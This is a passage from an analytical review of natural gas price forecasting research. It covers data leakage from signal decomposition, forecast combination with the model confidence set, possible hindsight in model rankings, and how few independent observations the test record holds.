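The liquid network's RMSE was about an eighth of the linear regression's, but the regression was a very weak benchmark. The team fitted it to the latest 30 days at a time, with about as many coefficients as days, so it mostly fitted noise. The comparison is also uneven because the regression was scored on 2,615 days and the networks on only 160.

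The study's R² values allow a fairer comparison with the no-change forecast. The best network had an R² of 0.057, so its squared error was 5.7% smaller than that of a forecast that always gave the average change over the test days. That average was probably close to zero, which would make this benchmark nearly the same as the no-change forecast and give an implied MSPE ratio of about 0.94. The ordinary LSTM had a slightly negative R², so it probably did no better than the no-change forecast.

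Bajatovic and colleagues measured the random walk's accuracy directly and found a gain of about the same size. Ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net, which are linear methods that shrink coefficients, were generally less accurate than the random walk. The network's gain comes from less than six months of test days, and the article reports no significance test for it. The 16% gain in the second test is significant at the 10% level, but only against a linear regression, which was among the least accurate models in the first test.

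A gain of about 5% over the random walk in next-day forecasts is believable because, in the data used for the liquid networks, part of a large daily move tended to reverse within a few days. None of those networks predicted the biggest moves, such as the one during the February 2021 freeze.

### Why accuracy tomorrow says little about next year

Suppose the gas price moves up or down by 10 cents at random every trading day, and a model predicts tomorrow's price exactly. For a forecast 250 trading days ahead, about a year, the other 249 moves are still unpredictable. The squared errors of independent moves add up, so the model's MSPE is 249 × 0.01 = 2.49, compared with 250 × 0.01 = 2.50 for the no-change forecast. The ratio a year ahead is therefore 0.996, even though the model predicts the next day's price perfectly.

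A method can also improve forecasts a year ahead but show no detectable gain a day ahead. An AR(1) in which 97% of any gap from the average price remains after a month has a theoretical MSPE ratio of 0.847 at 12 months. Over a single trading day, only about 0.15% of the gap closes, and the ratio is 0.9993. No test on 122 or 160 days could detect so small a gain, so a researcher who chose models by daily accuracy would have no reason to keep this one.

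Percentage errors can mislead in a similar way. Gandhi and Márton classify a mean absolute percentage error below 10% as very good, regardless of the forecast horizon. In Jin and Kim's test, a plain ARIMA model had an error of 8.8% four weeks ahead, so a "very good" rating doesn't require much skill in a calm market.

### How the future leaks into a forecast

Data leakage occurs when a model uses information from the test period before forecasting that period. Signal decomposition can cause leakage because most methods calculate each day's components from prices both before and after that day.

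Splitting a price series into components before setting aside the test days can leak future prices into a model's inputs. Suppose gas costs $3.00 on Monday, $3.00 on Tuesday and $3.60 on Wednesday, and the slow component on any day is the average price over that day and the days on either side. Tuesday's slow component is then (3.00 + 3.00 + 3.60) ÷ 3 = $3.20. A model that gets this value as an input on Tuesday can recover Wednesday's price exactly, as 3 × 3.20 − 3.00 − 3.00 = $3.60. A real forecaster could not have calculated the $3.20 on Tuesday, because it depends on Wednesday's price.

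Jin and Kim measured the flaw's effect by running their wavelet model with and without the correction. The table gives the RMSE in dollars. The corrected procedure worked only for even numbers of weeks.

| Weeks ahead | Network alone | With wavelets, whole series split first | With wavelets, leak corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.128 | – |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.129 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.130 | – |
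| 4 | 0.307 | 0.131 | 0.263 |

At four weeks, the wavelets seemed to cut the network's MSPE by 82%, but after the correction the cut was 27%. At two weeks, an apparent cut of 53% became an increase of 23%. The wavelet network's uncorrected error also hardly grew between one week and four, while the plain network's error more than doubled. An error that stays flat as the horizon lengthens is a warning sign, because more distant prices are harder to forecast.

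The remedy is to decompose only the prices known on each forecast date, make the forecast, add the next price and repeat. *Henry Hub monthly natural gas price forecasting using CEEMDAN–Bagging–HHO–SVR* (2023) does this for its main model, which forecasts one month ahead. For two rival methods, however, it still decomposes the whole series at once, which gives those versions an unfair advantage.

The main model also has a data leak, though a smaller one. The team rescaled the data to run from 0 to 1 before separating the test months, so the largest and smallest values in the test period could affect the scaling of the training data. The liquid-network study avoided this by recalculating the scaling from past data at each forecast date. The monthly study includes a no-change forecast as a benchmark, but only at the one-month horizon, where that benchmark is weak.

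### The longest horizons

Gandhi and Márton tested forecasts up to 90 trading days ahead, a little over four months. Decomposition cut the LSTM's MSPE by 72 to 86%, depending on the horizon, which is about as large as the false gain in Jin and Kim's uncorrected test. Gandhi and Márton describe decomposing the data set first, and they mention dividing it into training and test data only for the LSTM without decomposition. This order would leak information from the test period if the decomposition included that period, but they don't specify whether it did.

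The statistical support is also weaker than Gandhi and Márton claim. They treat large p-values as evidence that their model is better and conclude that it outperformed the plain LSTM at every horizon. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally accurate, so small values are evidence of a difference. The gain is significant at the 10% level at only five of the 13 horizons, none of them beyond 65 days.

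*Long-term forecast of energy commodities price using machine learning* (Herrera, Constantino and colleagues, 2019) is more relevant to long horizons. It compares neural networks and random forests with traditional econometric models on monthly International Monetary Fund prices for oil, coal and gas, including US gas. The machine-learning methods did better, but this doesn't show that they beat the no-change forecast for gas, because that forecast often beats traditional models such as ARIMA.

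Random forests have a particular weakness at long horizons. A standard regression tree forecasts an average of outcomes from its training data, so a forest can't predict a price outside the range in that data. Its forecasts therefore tend toward past price levels, which could help after a spike but would hurt after a lasting shift such as the shale boom. Forecasting price changes instead of prices removes the limit, along with much of this tendency.

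### Pretrained models

Developers now train large models on many unrelated time series. Such a model can forecast a series from its history without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that across 97 forecasting tasks, three of these models each had a lower overall error than every statistical or neural benchmark listed. An average over many kinds of data can hide poor results for prices, which are often much closer to a random walk than electricity demand is.

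There seems to be no published test of a pretrained time-series model or a language model on the Henry Hub price at horizons of several months. The nearest studies are *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026), which covers farm commodities, and *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), which covers electricity.

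Testing these models on old prices could overstate their accuracy because the prices may be in their training data. A language model's training data probably also includes news reports about past spikes. If either kind of model were used in 2026 to forecast the August 2022 price from data up to 2021, its forecast could partly reflect 2022 data it was trained on. Instructing a language model to ignore later events would not guarantee that they had no effect on its forecast.

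The safest test uses only prices from after the model's release, which leaves very few. According to the electricity study, the weights of Chronos Bolt, a widely used model family, date from November 26, 2024. By early December 2026, outcomes were known for only 13 of the monthly year-ahead forecasts made since then. One was for January 2026, when a no-change forecast from the year before was $3.59 too low, an error so large that this month alone could decide which method looked better.

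### What a multi-month test would need

A convincing test of machine learning at Henry Hub could follow the design of Baumeister and colleagues, with some additions:

- The models should forecast the monthly average price six to 24 months ahead, every month, over enough years to include several spikes and at least one lasting shift in the price level.
- At each forecast date, the researchers should repeat the scaling, decomposition, choice of variables and tuning with only the data available then.
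- Every method should face the same dates, and the benchmarks should include futures, an AR(1) and exponential smoothing as well as no change.
- The significance tests should allow for the overlap between long forecasts.

Even in a well-designed test, the models would have too little data. The first forecasts in the 27-year comparison used 253 months of prices, which were already too few for a VAR with 73 coefficients per equation. The smallest LSTM considered in the liquid-network study has four units, 30 input variables and more than 500 weights, and the largest has about 2,000 weights. Penalizing large weights, stopping training early and training one model on many commodities can all limit overfitting. Daily data would provide about 20 times as many observations but no additional winters or price spikes for a year-ahead model to learn from.

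## Combining forecasts

No method described so far was the most accurate at every horizon, and some did well for years and then failed badly. A forecaster who can't tell which method will do best next can average several. Baumeister and colleagues got their lowest errors this way. At 24 months, their best combination had an MSPE 54% lower than that of the no-change forecast, while no single method reduced it by more than 22%. The article is unclear about a detail of timing that determines whether a forecaster could have done this at the time.

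### Why an average can beat its components

Suppose two forecasts are right on average, and their errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ. The error of their average has a variance of

(s₁² + s₂² + 2 × ρ × s₁ × s₂) / 4

The table applies this to two forecasts with error variances of 1.00 and 1.21. The last column shows how large the worse forecast's variance could be before the average stopped beating the better forecast.

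| Correlation of the errors | Variance of the average's error | Break-even variance of the worse forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Averaging two forecasts nearly halves the squared error if their errors are uncorrelated, because one is often too high when the other is too low. But at a correlation of 0.9, both usually miss in the same direction, and using the better forecast alone is more accurate than averaging.

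Errors in gas price forecasts are highly correlated, because no method can predict events such as next winter's freeze. If many forecasts have the same MSPE and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the MSPE of their average is about ρ times that of a single forecast. The main tables of the gas study cover 49 methods, including the no-change forecast, and their MSPE ratios average 0.94 at 12 months and 0.99 at 24. The average of all 60 forecasts had ratios of 0.833 and 0.881. If the other 11 methods were similar, the ratios at both horizons imply a correlation of about 0.88. Averaging therefore removed about 11% of a typical method's squared error, and adding more methods of the same kind would remove hardly any more.

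Averaging forecasts also limits the damage when one model fails. *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2013) points out that even the most accurate oil models do not work equally well at all times. A forecaster who had relied only on the spread between gas and oil prices would have had no other forecasts to offset its errors in 2009.

### How the model confidence set chooses forecasts

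An average of 60 forecasts includes some bad ones. To remove them, the team used the model confidence set, a procedure that Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011. Each month, it works through these steps:

1. Collect the past squared errors of all 60 methods at the chosen horizon.
2. Test whether all the methods could be equally accurate, with the differences due to luck.
3. If the test rejects this, drop the worst method and test the rest again.
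4. Stop when the test no longer rejects. The remaining methods form the set.

The team chose a threshold that should give the set a 75% probability of containing the best method. To measure the role of chance, they resampled the past errors 10,000 times in blocks of 12 consecutive months, which preserves much of the overlap between neighboring forecasts.

The set is often too large to help much. At three months, it kept 57 of the 60 methods on average. At 24 months, it kept 35 on average, with a range of 1 to 46.

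The procedure also gives each method a p-value, which is higher for methods that are harder to rule out. The highest is always 1. In a stricter version, the team averaged only the methods with the highest or second-highest p-value. They ranked the methods on either their whole record since 1997 or only the past year. For the first year, when there was no record, they averaged all 60 methods.

The past-year ranking may largely reflect which method had the lowest MSPE over the year, with little statistical testing behind it. If the team kept the 12-month blocks for a 12-month record, every redraw contained the same 12 errors, so the redraws could not show how much of the ranking was due to chance.

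### Accuracy of the combinations

The table gives the MSPE ratios for combinations that weight all the included forecasts equally.

| Horizon (months) | All 60 methods | Methods in the confidence set | Top-ranked on whole record | Top-ranked on past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.831 | 0.491 |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.839 | 0.655 |
| 6 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.760 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 0.837 | 0.813 | 0.711 | 0.531 |
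| 12 | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.699 | 0.522 |
| 18 | 0.856 | 0.749 | 0.713 | 0.476 |
| 24 | 0.881 | 0.773 | 0.718 | 0.459 |

The average of all 60 methods' forecasts beat the no-change forecast at every horizon but never matched the best single method. That comparison is a little unfair, since nobody in 1997 knew which method would turn out best. The average of the confidence set roughly matched the best single method at 12 and 24 months. Combining the methods that ranked highest on their whole record gave an MSPE 8% below the best single method's at both horizons.

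Weighting the forecasts by past accuracy made little difference. The team weighted each forecast in inverse proportion to its past MSPE, which lowered the ratio for all 60 methods from 0.833 to 0.814 at 12 months and from 0.881 to 0.852 at 24 months. For the top-ranked methods, the ratios at those horizons changed by 0.001 or less. Such weights are close to equal; in the example above, they would be 55% and 45%, and with a correlation of 0.5 they would reduce the variance only from 0.828 to 0.820.

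### Which methods the ranking chose

VARs of production, storage and demand with constant volatility were throughout among the article's top-ranked methods for forecasts 12 months ahead. The other top-ranked methods changed with the state of the gas market. The team divided the market's history into the four periods that Stock and Zaragoza-Watkins proposed.

| Period | Other methods chosen |
|---|---|
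| To April 2006 | Spread models of gas and oil, often; models with changing volatility, a few times |
| April 2006 to January 2010 | Models with both fundamentals and oil, for a run of months at the start |
| January 2010 to May 2016 | Models with both fundamentals and oil, toward the end |
| From May 2016 | Models with both fundamentals and oil, regularly; futures |

Futures tied for the lowest 12-month ratio of any single method over the whole test but had no role in its first half. A ranking that keeps only the top one or two methods favors whichever did best in a particular period, and a consistently good method may never come first.

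The most frequent choice was the 12-lag VAR with fundamentals in log-levels, which on its own had almost twice the squared error of the no-change forecast. To contribute to a ratio of 0.522, it must have been accurate when chosen and very inaccurate otherwise. For example, if the months when it was chosen accounted for a third of the no-change forecast's squared error, and its ratio in those months was 0.5, its ratio in the remaining months would have been about 2.5.

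### When a 24-month forecast can be judged

The past-year ranking is fair only if it uses forecasts whose outcomes were already known. For example, at the end of January 2010, when a forecast for January 2012 was made, the latest 24-month forecast that could be scored was from January 2008. A fair ranking on the past year's outcomes would therefore use the forecasts made from February 2007 to January 2008. A ranking that used the forecasts made from January to December 2009 would depend on prices from 2011.

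That mistake would give the combination a large advantage. The outcomes of the 24-month forecasts made in December 2009 and January 2010 both depend on the same 23 months of news, so a method that was right about December 2011 would probably be nearly right about January 2012. The 12 most recent forecasts share an average of 73% of their news with the new one at a 24-month horizon and 46% at a 12-month horizon, while forecasts whose outcomes are already known share none.

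It is unclear whether the ranking is fair. Baumeister and colleagues describe a "real-life forecaster" who relies only on accuracy "observed over the past year", and they took great care over publication delays elsewhere in the study, which suggests that it is. But the article does not mention a delay that grows with the forecast horizon, and three of its details are hard to reconcile with such a delay.

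At every horizon, the forecaster averages all 60 methods during the first year and ranks them after that. The first forecasts date from January 1997, so no 24-month forecast could be checked until January 1999, a year after the ranking was due to start. The team may have counted the first year from the first outcome, or ranked the methods on forecasts at shorter horizons, but the article mentions neither.

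The combination's gain is also largest where a fair ranking would have the oldest information. Its MSPE was 41% below the best single method's at 24 months, compared with 31% at 12, yet a fair ranking for a 24-month forecast would rely on forecasts made two to three years earlier. Their 12 outcomes depend on only 35 months of news, less than one and a half separate two-year spans, so luck would heavily influence the order. Averaging can't explain the larger gain, because averaging two equally good forecasts with a correlation of 0.88 lowers the MSPE by only 6%. The chosen forecasts themselves must have had a ratio of about 0.49.

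The third detail is the frequent choice of the 12-lag VAR. An unstable model makes extreme forecasts, and one of them may be the closest to the actual price when it moves sharply. A ranking made with hindsight would therefore favor such a model. A ranking made without hindsight could also choose it after a good year, but the model would then have to keep forecasting well for the choice to help.

The one-month ratio of 0.491 is less puzzling, although it is also far below the 0.671 of the best single method, the last daily price. The outcome of the previous month's one-month forecast is already known, so the delay hardly matters. The last daily price did much better after September 2005, with a ratio of 0.439. Ranking methods by recent accuracy could have limited its use in bad spells and favored it later, while ranking them on the whole record would have kept counting its early misses, which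 fits the much weaker ratio of 0.831. There is no obvious counterpart at 24 months, where futures, for example, had a ratio of 0.799 after September 2005.

The working paper does not settle the question. Its 2024 abstract, by Baumeister and colleagues, describes choosing models in real time by "their most recent performance" and does not mention the model confidence set. The published abstract also describes real-time selection but presents the model confidence set as a novel criterion, so at least the description of the method changed.

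These details raise the possibility that later prices entered the ranking, but they don't prove it. Rerunning the selection with an explicit delay would settle the question, and the team has put its data in the journal's public archive. It has also extended its database of first-published figures to at least March 2026, so anyone could test the selection on months after the study ended. No replication seems to have been published so far.

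Until someone runs that check, the whole-record ratios of 0.699 and 0.718 are a safer guide to what selection can achieve. The same timing question applies to them, but less strongly. By January 2010, the record contained 156 earlier forecasts at the 24-month horizon, and only 23 still had unknown outcomes. The share with unknown outcomes was much higher in the first few years. Averaging all 60 methods throughout avoids the problem because it needs no ranking.

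### Other combination studies

A separate project, *Forecasting oil and gas Prices* (Aag, Bjørnland and Eliassen, 2024), adapted oil price models to the Henry Hub spot price and found that combined forecasts consistently beat traditional benchmarks. In a later version, *Forecasting Oil and Natural Gas Prices* (Aag, Bjørnland and Eliassen, 2025), combinations also beat the individual models, and the gains were considerably larger for gas than for oil. The later test was "pseudo-real-time", which usually means the researchers used today's revised data up to each forecast date instead of the figures first published.

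Aag and colleagues found that weights based on past performance worked best for gas and equal weights worked best for oil. In the larger gas study, adjusting the weights of the methods it kept had a tiny effect, and dropping methods helped far more. Dropping a method amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so both projects suggest that past accuracy helps in choosing among gas forecasts.

Research on oil suggests the usual size of these gains. Baumeister, Kilian and Lee (2014), in *Are there gains from pooling real-time oil price forecasts?*, found that pooled forecasts had an MSPE 3% to 29% below that of the no-change forecast. For gas, the whole-record ranking reduced MSPE by 30% at 12 months and 28% at 24, around the top of that range. The past-year ranking reduced it by 48% and 54%, far above the range.

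Forecasters can also correct forecasts for bias before averaging them. In *Quantifying time-varying forecast uncertainty and risk for the real price of oil*, Aastveit, Cross and van Dijk (2021) update the weights over time and estimate how each model's bias changes. Averaging alone cannot remove a bias that all the forecasts share, as when gas futures prices and EIA forecasts were both too high. A correction could help if such a bias lasted long enough to estimate, but earlier attempts to adjust gas futures for bias mostly made them less accurate.

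## How far the measured gains can be trusted

All the gains in the 27-year comparison, including those from combined forecasts, come from the same 325 months of gas prices. Those months contain only 13 separate two-year periods, and a few price spikes produced much of the squared error. A joint test of 60 methods could not rule out, at any horizon, that the no-change forecast was as accurate as the best of them. The best reason to believe the gains at nine to 18 months is that very different methods achieved them, though most of those methods rely on price spikes fading.

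### How much evidence 27 years contain

By February 2024 the outcomes of 302 two-year forecasts were known. Neighboring forecasts cover overlapping periods, so mostly the same news affects their outcomes, and the 302 contain far less information than 302 independent forecasts would.

A rough calculation shows how much less. If every month brings an independent shock of the same typical size, the errors of two no-change forecasts made *k* months apart have a correlation of 1 − k/h at horizon *h*. If the errors are also normally distributed, their squares have a correlation of (1 − k/h)². Then *n* overlapping forecasts are worth about

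n / [1 + 2 × sum of (1 − k/h)² for k from 1 to h − 1]

independent ones. At 24 months the bottom of the fraction is 16, so 302 forecasts are worth about 19. That is slightly more than the 13 separate periods, because overlapping forecasts still add some information.

The last column of the table gives the approximate standard error of an MSPE ratio for two equally accurate methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.88. The results for combined forecasts imply this correlation at 12 and 24 months.

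| Horizon (months) | Forecasts with known outcomes | Separate periods | Equivalent independent forecasts | Standard error of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 | 325 | 325 | 5% |
| 6 | 320 | 54 | 79 | 11% |
| 12 | 314 | 27 | 39 | 15% |
| 18 | 308 | 18 | 26 | 19% |
| 24 | 302 | 13 | 19 | 22% |

By this measure, the 24% gain from futures at 12 months is a little under two standard errors, and the 11% gain at 24 months is about half a standard error. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because shocks to the gas price vary greatly in size. Collecting data for another 13 separate two-year periods will take until 2050.

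### How one spike can decide a comparison

As an invented example, suppose a researcher scores 120 monthly forecasts from one method, six of which were made during a price spike. In the other 114 months, the method is slightly less accurate than the no-change forecast.

| Months | Number | No-change error | Method's error | No-change squared errors, total | Method's squared errors, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
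| Ordinary | 114 | $1.00 | $1.10 | 114 | 138 |
| Spike | 6 | $6.00 | $4.00 | 216 | 96 |
| All | 120 | – | – | 330 | 234 |

The MSPE ratio is 234 ÷ 330 = 0.71, a 29% gain, although the method was less accurate in 95% of the months. Without the spike, the ratio would be 1.21. The mean absolute errors are almost identical, at $1.25 for the no-change forecast and $1.245 for the method.

A significance test can also be misleading here. Treating the 120 months as independent puts the average difference in squared error about two standard errors from zero, which would normally count as significant. But all six large differences come from one spike. Grouping the months into 20 blocks of six, with the whole spike in one block, reduces the distance from zero to 0.8 standard errors.

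Real spikes are just as influential. The no-change forecasts made at the peaks of December 2000, October 2005, June 2008 and August 2022 missed the price a year later by $6.60, $7.57, $8.89 and $6.23. The squares of those four errors add up to 219, about the same total as 97 months with errors of $1.50 each.

This weighting suits a buyer for whom one very large miss is worse than many small ones, but it is less suitable for someone who wants a forecast that is usually closer to the eventual price than the current price is.

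Baumeister and colleagues found that leaving out the pandemic months made little difference to their results. That is reassuring about the economic data, but gas cost only about $2 in 2020, so those months contributed little squared error. Leaving out the months around the four peaks would be a harder test.

### The joint test of 60 methods

The team also applied the model confidence set to the whole record to see which of the 60 methods could still be the best. It ruled out almost none at horizons of up to nine months, and kept 43 of them (72%) at 18 and 24 months. The no-change forecast based on the monthly average stayed in the set at every horizon but was never among the top-ranked methods. The no-change forecast based on the last daily price ranked first at one month but was excluded at 12 and 18 months.

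A method can stay in the set even if it forecasts poorly. At the nine-month horizon, the procedure seems to have kept even the 12-lag VAR with fundamentals in log-levels, whose squared error was 53% larger than that of the no-change forecast. A test that cannot reject a method this inaccurate has little chance of rejecting the no-change forecast.

The joint result can be consistent with significant results for individual methods because the joint test requires a larger gap. The Diebold-Mariano test of futures at 12 months makes one comparison, so a gap of two standard errors is enough. The joint test covers many comparisons, and the largest gap among them will often be large by luck. With 60 independent comparisons between equally accurate methods, the largest gap would exceed 2.6 standard errors a quarter of the time. The actual threshold is lower because the methods' errors are correlated,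 but it is still higher than for a single comparison. There can therefore be evidence that futures beat the no-change forecast, but not enough to identify the best of the 60 methods.

EIA's forecasts were probably not part of the joint test, because they began only in 2005 and reach just 12 months ahead in every issue. Only the pairwise test therefore supports their significant gains at nine and 12 months.

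The procedure may also exclude methods too readily at long horizons. Its 12-month blocks are too short for 24-month forecasts, which overlap for up to 23 months. Under the same assumptions as in the first table, 12-month blocks capture only about half of the relevant variance at 24 months, which makes the standard errors about a quarter too small. When the team ran the procedure month by month, the 24-month set contained 35 methods on average, compared with 43 on the full record. More data should normally narrow the set, so some of the earlier exclusions probably did not last.

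### What testing many methods does to the results

If 60 methods were as accurate as the no-change forecast and their results were independent, about six would still pass a test at the 10% level. The chance that at least one would pass is 99.8%.

Baumeister and colleagues report far fewer tests than this. Their main tables give significance results for 50 ratios, covering futures, EIA, the last daily price and exponential smoothing at various horizons, with two sample periods for some of them. Eighteen are significant gains, whereas chance would produce about five. But the 18 are not separate discoveries. Two are the one-month advantage of the last daily price, which mostly reflects its use of newer information. The other 16 come from three methods, often at neighboring horizons or in overlapping years.

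A stricter standard would divide the significance level by the number of methods tested. With four methods at one horizon, a result would need to be significant at 1.25% to count as significant at 5% overall. At 12 months, the full-period futures result, EIA's result and the smoothing result are all significant at 5%, but the tables mark only the 5% and 10% levels, so it is unclear whether any would meet the stricter standard.

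When the best of many methods is chosen by measured accuracy, that measurement tends to exaggerate how accurate the method is. Suppose 60 methods have the same true MSPE ratio of 0.85, and chance shifts each measured ratio independently, typically by 0.05. The lowest measured ratio would average about 0.73. Many of the 60 methods are close variants, so the actual exaggeration is probably smaller.

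This problem is most serious for the VARs, for which the team compared several lag lengths, two ways of entering the variables, and versions with and without changing volatility. It is least serious for futures and the EIA's forecasts, which the team used almost as published, and for smoothing, whose weight came from earlier work on other data.

### Whether the gains last

At 24 months, the one-lag VAR of production, storage and demand was one of the best methods early in the test, then lost much of its advantage before recovering by the end. The study tracks this with a cumulative MSPE ratio, which understates how bad the middle years were because it includes all the forecasts since 1997. For example, if a method's cumulative ratio rises from 0.70 after ten years to 0.90 a few years later, and the no-change forecast's squared errors add up to the same total in both periods, the method's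 ratio in the later period alone is 1.10, which is worse than the no-change forecast.

The VAR's measured gain therefore depends on when the evaluation ends. Its final ratio of about 0.85 at 24 months includes the recovery and would have been much less favorable if the evaluation had stopped in the middle years. Exponential smoothing's gain at this horizon is more convincing because it stayed roughly constant.

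In an appendix, Baumeister and colleagues divide the record into the four periods that Stock and Zaragoza-Watkins proposed, and report "striking changes in the predictive power and relevance of different models" across periods and horizons. But splitting the sample leaves very little evidence about each period.

| Period | Months in the test | Separate 12-month periods | Separate 24-month periods |
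|---|---|---|---|
| February 1997 to March 2006 | 110 | 9 | 4 |
| April 2006 to December 2009 | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| January 2010 to April 2016 | 76 | 6 | 3 |
| May 2016 to February 2024 | 94 | 7 | 3 |

A method that did well at the 24-month horizon in the second period may have correctly forecast little more than the collapse in the gas price after June 2008. Duangnate and Mjelde (2020), in *Prequential forecasting in the presence of structure breaks in natural gas spot markets*, found two possible breaks in US gas markets at different dates, around 2000 and 2009.

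The clearest reason for caution is how futures prices performed after 2010. Farag compared month-end gas futures with the last daily price, using data from 2010 to 2022. Futures were less accurate at nine and 12 months (an MSPE ratio of 1.07) and slightly more accurate at six, 18 and 24 months (0.97), but none of the gains was significant. At these horizons the last daily price is usually easier to beat than the monthly average, so futures would probably have looked worse against the average. By contrast, Baumeister and colleagues found a 20% gain at 12 months for September 2005 to February 2024.

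Price spikes probably explain much of this disagreement. Farag's test leaves out the year-long falls that followed the peaks of 2000, 2005 and 2008. It includes the rise to the August 2022 peak, which a forecast of falling prices would have missed, but ends before August 2023, when the price was 71% below that peak.

In those years, futures still correctly predicted whether the price would rise or fall 61 to 66% of the time at horizons of six months or more, and these results are all significant at the 5% level. Price spikes cannot dominate this score because every month counts equally.

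### Whether the gains apply to the quoted price

A company that buys gas pays the nominal price, while Baumeister and colleagues mainly forecast the real price. They repeat the evaluation for the nominal price in an appendix but draw no conclusions from it in the main article. The scores for the nominal price can be expected to differ somewhat from those for the real price.

First, the benchmark depends on whether the price being forecast is real or nominal. A no-change forecast of the real price implies that the nominal price will rise with inflation, which makes its errors larger when gas is getting cheaper in real terms. Farag's results for crude oil suggest that this can matter. Futures reduced the MSPE at 12 months by 18% for the real oil price but by 12% for the nominal price, and at 21 months by 34% and 25%. The effect should be smaller for gas, whose price swings are much larger relative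 to inflation.

Second, measuring errors in real prices gives earlier years more weight. Consumer prices rose by roughly 70% between the end of 2001 and August 2023, so a nominal miss of $1.00 in 2001 counts almost three times as much in the real MSPE as the same miss in 2023. Using nominal prices would probably reduce the gain from futures at six months and increase it at 24 months, since their six-month forecasts did worse after 2005 and their 24-month forecasts did better.

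Chinn and Coibion, as well as Reeve and Vigfusson, used nominal prices when they found gains for futures before 2010, so those gains did not come from removing inflation. The main article includes no comparable check for the VARs.

### Whether a forecaster could have had these methods in 1997

The tests of combined forecasts treat all 60 methods as available in January 1997, although several did not exist then. The three models built to explain past gas prices were published more than 15 years later. The rule for setting the strength of shrinkage was published in 2015, and the version of changing volatility that the study used was published in 2020.

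Hindsight also influenced some modeling choices. The team chose capacity utilization as its measure of the economy partly because the pandemic distorted it least, which nobody could have known in 1997. The broad activity index that worked equally well was not available in real time until 2001. The team estimated the explanatory models with one lag because its earlier results had shown that short models forecast gas prices better. Those results came from the same years the team then used to score the models.

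Even when using real-time data, a forecaster who estimates a model only on data from before 1997 can still benefit from knowing which kind of model worked afterward.

The simplest results are less vulnerable because futures prices, the AR(1) and exponential smoothing were all available in 1997. Only the smoothing weight came later. These three methods reduced the MSPE by 16 to 24% at 12 months, so most of the gain at that horizon does not depend on later inventions. VARs with some form of shrinkage were also available in 1997.

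### How far the methods confirm one another

At nine, 12 and 18 months, the MSPE ratios for futures, the one-lag VAR, exponential smoothing and the AR(1) were all between 0.75 and 0.86. Since 2005, EIA's forecasts have had larger gains at nine and 12 months. These methods use different information, from traders' bids to drilling data, so their agreement makes it less likely that the gains come from a lucky choice of model.

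However, all the full-period ratios use the same benchmark and the same outcomes. If the no-change forecast was unusually poor in those years, every method that predicted a fall after a spike would look good. The value of agreement depends on how strongly luck affects the methods together. If *k* measured gains all have a correlation of *r* with one another, they are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

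independent results. Four gains with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2. The true correlation is unknown, but it must be high for smoothing and the AR(1), which both use only past prices and move the forecast away from a spike.

Futures are more independent, though not completely. Haag and colleagues compared them with a rule that predicts a partial reversal of the latest price change. The table gives the results for gas since 2005, converted from RMSE to MSPE ratios. A ratio below 1 means futures were more accurate than the rule.

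| Futures price relative to current price | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15% below | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 5 to 15% below | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 5 to 15% above | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| More than 15% above | 0.96 | 1.32 |

Futures clearly beat the rule only when they were far below the current price. In those months, traders seem to have had information about how fast a spike would fade that the rule didn't include. When futures were above the current price (contango), the rule was much more accurate than futures at the 12-month horizon, though it benefited somewhat from having its coefficients estimated on the whole sample.

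The VAR was only 9% more accurate than the AR(1) at 12 months, so most of its gain over the no-change forecast may also come from mean reversion.

Other commodities provide some support for mean reversion. In the Federal Reserve data, price changes over one year tended to partly reverse over the next for ten of 12 commodities. The slope of one year's change on the previous year's was −0.29 for gas, compared with −0.16 and −0.23 for two kinds of crude oil and −0.20 for gasoline. The ten results are not independent, because events such as the 2008 crash affected many commodities at once. Short samples also tend to make such slopes look more negative than they are.
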